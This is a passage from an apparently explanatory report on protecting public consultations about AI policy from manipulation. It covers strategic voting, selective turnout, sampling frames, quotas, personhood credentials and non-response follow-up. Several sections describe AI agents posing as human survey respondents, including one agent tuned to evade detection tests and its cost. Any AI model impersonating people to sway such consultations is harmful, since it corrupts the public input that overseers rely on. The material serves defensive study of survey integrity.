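A campaign that can see running totals can put its votes where they will have the most effect. Suppose 20 statements each have a majority in favour, with leads of 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 390 votes. A campaign has 100 false accounts, and each account may vote on five statements. If the campaign cannot see the totals and spreads its 500 votes evenly, it adds 25 votes against each statement and defeats one. If it can see them, it can defeat the five statements with the smallest leads without increasing the corrupted share of all votes.

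Early results can also change what honest people do. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) stress in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that data can depend on an algorithm's earlier output even when nobody means harm. They mention crowdsourcing platforms, where contributors adjust their behaviour to the scores they see. In a consultation, people may not bother to reply if their side seems certain to lose.

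Suppose 2,000 honest people are evenly divided, but supporters are better organised and make up 120 of the first 200 to reply. The consultation's organiser publishes the early result of 60% support, and a quarter of the remaining 920 opponents then decide not to reply. The final count is 1,000 in favour and 770 against, or 56.5% support. The supporters' campaign only had to persuade them to reply early, and nobody sent a false response.

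The simplest defence is to publish nothing, and keep secret which submissions were sampled, until the consultation closes. According to Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, an organiser who publishes results from a sample during the consultation can keep them accurate throughout by using reservoir sampling with a slightly larger sample. Bernoulli sampling can't do this, because its first few picks may be unrepresentative. People may still react to the published numbers, even if they are accurate. Comparing answers from before and after each publication may show whether they did, though other events that week could have caused the change.

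### Influence over the questions

Every guarantee so far concerns the answers to a given list of questions. When participants can add statements, attackers can also influence the list.

This matters most when the organiser combines the answers into one figure. Suppose a survey has ten questions on privacy and ten on creative freedom. On average, 70% of people want stricter rules on the privacy questions and 30% do on the creative freedom questions, so average support for stricter rules is 50%. If a group gets 20 more privacy questions onto the list, the average rises to 60%, even though everyone answers honestly and nobody changes their mind. An organiser can prevent this by fixing the weight of each topic in advance. If the two topics have equal weights, the average stays at 50% however many questions each one has.

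The way a question divides its options can also change the result. If 55% of people want a chatbot to give a warning and 45% want none, a yes/no question produces a majority for warnings. If the form instead splits "yes" into a long warning with 30% support and a short one with 25%, "no warning" becomes the most popular choice. This can happen even with a perfect sample, so none of the bounds on ε or u would reveal it.

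Moderation can limit these effects, but it gives the same influence to the moderators. In Anthropic's exercise, moderators removed about three quarters of the submitted statements. If moderators reject a statement, the data contain no responses to it, and no estimator can recover the answers people would have given.

The organiser may also bias the result. Baum describes how designers could use loaded wording, restrict the available answers, or choose whichever defensible method seems most likely to give the result they want. Outsiders can also try to influence the designers. Organisers can publish the questions, the reasons for rejecting statements and the method for summarising responses before the first response arrives, so that critics can object before anyone knows whom the choices favour.

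### Which premise each attack breaks

| What attackers influence | Premise that fails | Can the answers reveal it? | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption chosen after seeing the responses | The corruption does not depend on the sample | Not reliably | A summary built from averages |
| How many honest people reply | ε depends only on how many false responses attackers send | Only if the false responses stand out | A separate estimate of ε for each consultation |
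| Which honest people reply | Those who reply represent those who would have replied | No | A limit on the missing share, from outside the table |
| Submissions that react to a random sample | Submissions do not depend on which earlier ones the organiser kept | Yes, by comparing the sample with the full set | A larger sample, kept secret until the end |
| Responses that react to early results | People decide whether and how to reply without knowing the totals | Sometimes, by comparing early and late answers | No publication before closing |
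| Which questions people answer | The questions do not depend on the attackers | No, but anyone can read the list | Topics, weights and wording fixed in advance |

Selective participation is the hardest of these problems for an open call, because the organiser has no list of the people who might have replied. An organiser who invites people from a sampling frame can at least count the invitees who did not reply.

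## Controlling who is sampled

In an open call, attackers can send as many responses as they like. Organisers can remove most of that power by choosing whom to ask. This requires a list of eligible people, a random draw from it and several smaller decisions, each of which reduces access or privacy to some extent.

### The list to draw from

A sampling frame limits attackers to the places they hold on it. Someone who could send 90,000 responses to an open call gains nothing from doing so if the organiser counts only responses with an invitation code.

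Governments can draw participants from population registers, electoral rolls or lists of addresses. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) mentions that organisers of citizens' assemblies (randomly selected groups of residents who study a question and recommend a policy) dial random phone numbers in France. In Germany, municipalities hold the contact details, so an organiser can write to people in only a limited number of cities. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues) studies how to pick those cities so that every resident still has the same chance of selection. Even with equal chances, a draw of cities will usually miss a group concentrated in one town, and will occasionally give it far more than its share of the invitations.

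Every sampling frame leaves some people out. An electoral roll omits residents who cannot vote, and an address list omits people with no fixed address. Drawing a larger sample from the same frame does not include them. The organiser also learns the names of the people it invites, which may make some of them less frank.

An AI developer's list of user accounts is its most obvious sampling frame but a poor one, because it omits everyone who does not use the product and counts accounts instead of people. If 1% of users hold ten accounts each and the rest hold one, that 1% holds about 9% of the accounts.

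### Paid panels and AI respondents

Organisations without a register often buy access to a panel run by a survey company, as Anthropic did in 2023. Panel members sign themselves up and are paid to answer, so a panel is closer to an open call with screening than to a random draw.

The check sometimes fails. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports evidence of a global trade in survey answers, including Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker identification numbers for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and wanted the fee.

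Software can now do this work too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. He concluded that a coherent answer is no longer evidence that a human wrote it, and urged researchers to reconsider cheap online samples that anyone can join. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a managed panel, where the company tracks devices and behaviour over time. They published the reply themselves after the journal rejected it. One of them works for Prolific, a panel company, and another used to advise it.

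Westwood and Samuel Frederick later audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting behaviour to detect AI, but Rothschild and colleagues argue that the rate they reported is probably too high. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same detection tests to 211 people in person, to AI agents and to respondents from seven online platforms. They kept the five tests that best separated humans from agents. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these tests. The last column below corrects for such false alarms with the formula given earlier for screens, assuming that the tests catch every AI agent.

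| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 40% |

The estimates may be too high, because people at home can paste text or look up answers in ways that people under supervision cannot. The gap between Prolific and the in-person group is small enough to be due to chance. The estimates may instead be too low if some agents went undetected, though Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely. Agents that ran unaided on an extended version of Westwood's instructions failed the tests every time, and so did six agents that outside experts built without knowing the tests.

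A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would run it to earn survey fees. But a company might run it to influence rules for AI, and a thousand responses would cost about $6,000 plus the price of getting a thousand accounts onto the panel. For a consultation, the enrolment checks therefore matter more than the running cost, and organisers should change their tests often and keep them secret.

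The study also shows how such responses can bias the answers to a question about AI. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The Mechanical Turk average was 2.33. Removing the flagged responses lowered it to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average of about 0.85.

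An earlier study, funded by Prolific and using Prolific's own detector, also found differences between suppliers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

Open links fare much worse. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that was promoted through clinics and social media in September 2025 and expected to get about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

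Real participants also use chatbots for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though that doesn't establish what they pasted. Using a chatbot this way adds to ε only if it supplies the opinion rather than tidying up the participant's own, and the text will often look the same in both cases.

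### Random invitations when few people reply

Suppose an organiser invites people at random from a proper sampling frame. Attackers hold 1% of the places in the frame and all of them reply, while 5% of honest invitees reply. These figures are assumed, but low reply rates are common. For every 10,000 invitations, 100 go to attackers and 9,900 to honest people, of whom 495 reply. Attackers then make up 100 of the 595 respondents, or about 17%.

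In general, if attackers hold a share a of the frame and honest invitees reply at rate r, the corrupted share is

ε = a/(a + (1 − a)r).

This is the same formula as for sparse votes, with the reply rate in place of the fraction of statements that honest people vote on. The table keeps a at 1%. Its last column gives ε/(1 − ε), the width of the range for honest support on a yes/no question.

| Honest invitees who reply | Attackers among respondents | Width of the range for honest support |
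|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 20 points |
| 10% | 9% | 10 points |
| 20% | 5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 2% | 2 points |
| 100% | 1% | 1 point |

Doubling the reply rate halves the width. Sending more invitations at the same reply rate doesn't reduce it, because attackers receive 1% of those invitations too. If attackers deter half of the honest people who would have replied, the reply rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the corrupted share rises to 29%.

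The account list shows how much the sampling frame matters, because 1% of people held 9% of its entries. If they all reply when sampled and only 5% of the others do, they make up about two thirds of the respondents.

### Quotas, weights and false descriptions

Honest people also reply at unequal rates. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) study the consequences in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*. Organisers of an assembly first invite a large random sample, then choose the panel from those who volunteer, using quotas to make it resemble the population.

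In their example, which uses proportions from a real selection, an organiser wants ten people to discuss climate policy. A fifth of the population is less concerned about climate change, so that group gets two seats. The organiser invites 1,000 households and 100 people volunteer, of whom only 4 are less concerned. If the invited households mirror the population, about 2% of the less concerned and 12% of the rest volunteered.

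A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of being selected. By claiming to be less concerned, the same person becomes one of five people competing for two seats, which raises the chance to 40%. If the lie succeeds, the concerned majority also gains a seat meant for the minority. Flanigan and colleagues point out that no selection rule can both be representative and remove this incentive, because when groups volunteer at different rates, a panel that matches the population has to give their members different chances of selection.

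The selection rule still affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying. Leximin, which assemblies widely use, raises the lowest selection chance as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that some combinations of characteristics are so scarce that the quotas depend on them, and a volunteer who correctly guesses and claims one can make their selection certain. Flanigan and colleagues construct pools of any size in which one person raises their chance from 0 to 1 this way, and in which a coalition captures one seat for each of its members, up to nearly half the panel.

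Rules that keep the highest selection chance low do better. Under some assumptions about the pool, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of volunteers n grows, and no rule can make it shrink faster. But these rules often give many volunteers no chance of being selected.

De Azevedo and Gölz propose choosing uniformly among all panels that satisfy the quotas. This is simple to explain as drawing names at random and redrawing until the quotas are met. Their algorithm produces the same result much faster, and it worked for 78 of 86 real selections. They prove that the method resists false descriptions as well as any rule can, under assumptions equivalent to Flanigan and colleagues'. It also makes the outcome as unpredictable as possible, so bribing people beforehand is less useful. However, volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under Leximin.

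Most consultations on AI values do not seat a panel, but many weight answers to match the population, which creates the same incentive to lie. In the climate example, a survey organiser would give each concerned respondent a weight of 80/96, or 0.83. Someone who falsely claims to belong to the scarce group becomes one of five people in it, each with a weight of 4. The lie multiplies their influence by 4.8, as it did their chance of a seat.

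An organiser can avoid much of this by basing quotas and weights on facts that the sampling frame already records, such as age and district. Organisers cannot check people's opinions, but leaving them out of the quotas means accepting whatever imbalance of opinion the volunteers bring.

A panel can also become unrepresentative after selection if some members drop out at the last minute. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortiton*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) study how to choose a panel that stays representative despite such dropouts.

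### One response per person

The cheapest way to limit each person to one response is to print a single-use code in their invitation letter. This requires no new personal data, but it doesn't verify who uses the code, so a relative may answer instead or the recipient may sell the code.

The organiser of an open call sends no letters, but might ask participants for a personhood credential, a digital proof that the holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (2024) says the issuer should check that nobody enrols twice and should limit theft and transfer by requiring holders to renew or confirm the credential regularly. The organiser should learn only that the holder has a valid credential and, if the holder agrees, that it has not yet been used in that consultation.

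Issuers have tried several ways of checking that a person is real and not already enrolled. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) lists a test that separates humans from machines (Idena), a face scan (Humanode) and vouching by existing members (BrightID and Proof of Humanity). Each is likely to exclude some people, such as those who fail the test because of a disability, refuse to hand over biometric data, or know no members. With government-issued credentials, the government may also be able to compel services to hand over their records, which might make respondents hesitate to criticise its AI policy.

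The "one per person" limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person could submit three responses to a consultation that accepts credentials from three issuers. A credential that discloses so little also does not show where the holder lives. Requiring one could have stopped repeat responses to the Irish consultation on vaping, but not responses from abroad.

Borrowed and rented identities are the hardest case. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses World ID, which uses a biometric check to tie one credential to one human body. It observes that World ID's guarantees hold only to the extent that nobody can resell the credential, share it, or have automated agents produce it. Frequent renewal makes renting more awkward, though the owner can renew on the renter's behalf. The trade in Mechanical Turk accounts suggests that a market in credentials would appear if the consultation's results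 mattered enough.

Random invitations make it more expensive to influence a consultation with rented identities. Suppose the organiser invites 20,000 people, or 2%, from a sampling frame of a million. A party that rents identities in advance would need about 25,000 to control 500 invitees, whereas in an open call it would need 500. This advantage disappears if the party can find out who was invited and approach only them, so the organiser should keep the list of invitees secret.

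Identity checks also keep honest people away. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted in Planning Magazine, says online comments allow people with caring duties, shift work, disabilities or trouble getting about to take part. She warns that intrusive checks and the fear of data leaks can put people off, and suggests asking for as little as a postcode. Anyone can type in a plausible postcode, so this stops only careless outsiders. In the same article, Nader Afzalan, who runs a community-engagement company, suggests validating people first and then letting them comment anonymously. That should help respondents speak frankly if they believe the organiser separates names from answers.

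### Assigning statements at random

When participants choose what to vote on, attackers can put all their votes where they matter most. Suppose 1,000 honest participants each vote on 34 of 275 statements, which gives about 124 honest votes per statement. If an attacker's 100 false accounts all vote on the same statement, they supply 45% of its votes. If the organiser instead gives every account 34 statements at random, only about 12 of the false accounts see that statement. They supply 9% of its votes, the same as the false accounts' share of all accounts.

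Random assignment cannot push the share any lower than that, so it does not replace a frame or an identity check. It also fails if people can skip statements until they reach the one they want. The organiser should therefore keep each person's list fixed and record a skip as a skip. Participants with a strong interest in one subject may then never get to vote on it, but a separate comment box lets them put their reasons on record without affecting the count.

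X now uses a version of this in Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues simulated an attack in which the accounts had to be able to rate the particular notes they wanted to promote. Their remedy still lets everyone rate any note, but it also calculates a second score for each note using only ratings that X asked contributors for. If the two scores differ by more than a set threshold, X does not display the note as helpful.

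They estimate the benefit with the cost model that gave $30.50 for manipulating one note. If X draws 1% of accounts at random for each note, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to have ten of them in the sample, which raises the cost to about $3,000. This figure is calculated from assumed prices, and no measurement of the live system supports it. The model also assumes that the requests reach a random sample. X solicits ratings partly through a "Needs Your Help" tab, which, according to Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, shows contributors ten posts. If contributors can choose which of the ten to rate, the sample is not quite random.

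X keeps the free ratings because it wants to publish notes quickly. A month-long consultation has less need for speed and can use the votes on assigned statements as its result.

### Following up people who do not reply

An organiser can get about 990 honest replies by inviting 20,000 people and hearing from 5% of the honest ones, or by inviting 2,000 and hearing from half of the honest ones. If attackers make up 1% of the frame and all of them reply, the first approach brings in 200 attackers, or 17% of replies, and the second brings in 20, or 2%. Reminders, phone calls and visits are expensive, but in this example raising the response rate with them improves robustness more than any estimator could.

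They also reduce the uncertainty about honest people who stay silent. Suppose 20,000 people receive invitations and 1,000 reply, 51% of them in favour of a proposal. Even if every reply is genuine, support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, because 19,000 people did not reply. The organiser then picks 500 of the silent at random and tries every available means to get an answer from them. 300 answer, and 135 of those are in favour.

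Support among the silent group therefore lies between 27% (135 of 500) and 67% (335 of 500), depending on the views of the 200 who still did not answer. Weighting the two groups by size puts overall support between 28% and 66%, before allowing for sampling error. If the 200 have the same views as the 300 who did answer, overall support is about 45%, and the early replies overstated it by six points.

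The follow-up includes only people who did not reply at first, so attackers who reply at once cannot affect it. If all 200 attackers held back to try to get into it, only about 5 of them would be among the 500 people the organiser follows up with.

The organiser has to record who has replied in order to follow up with those who haven't, and should store that record separately from the answers. Repeated calls annoy people, and some will answer carelessly to end them. Payments raise the reply rate but also let people sell their invitations for more. People who didn't reply because they fear an employer have no reason to feel safer after more reminders.

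### Comparing the invited sample with the open call

Many organisers will want to keep an open call, since it gives a voice to people whom a random draw would miss. They can run both with the same questions and compare the results. Suppose support for a proposal is 62% in the open call and 51% in an invited sample of 1,000. The margin of error for the sample is

1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49/1,000) = 3.1 percentage points.

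The 11-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. People who answered the open call differ from people who answered the invitation.

This doesn't prove an attack. Supporters may simply have been keener to reply, as creators were in the British consultation on copyright and AI.

A call-back audit can help tell these explanations apart. If honest respondents to the open call were also 51% in favour, false supporters would have to make up 22% of it to raise the total to 62%, because 0.11/0.49 is 0.22. If the audit finds that ε is no more than 10%, honest support in the open call would still be at least about 58%, even if every false submission was in favour, and self-selection would have to explain most of the gap.

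The invited sample should be checked in the same way. If attackers make up 17% of it, as in the example with a 5% reply rate, support among honest respondents could be between 41% and 61%, and the top of that range is close to the open call's result. At a 50% reply rate, the range is 50% to 52%. A three-point margin of error covers only random sampling error, so an organiser who publishes it without the reply rate makes the sample look much more reliable than it may be.

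Agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because a campaign on one side can cancel out self-selection on the other. With 100 questions, the results would differ by more than the margin on about five by chance alone, so a single modest gap means little. A large gap on the few questions that matter to one industry, with close agreement on the rest, would be a much better reason to audit the responses to those questions.
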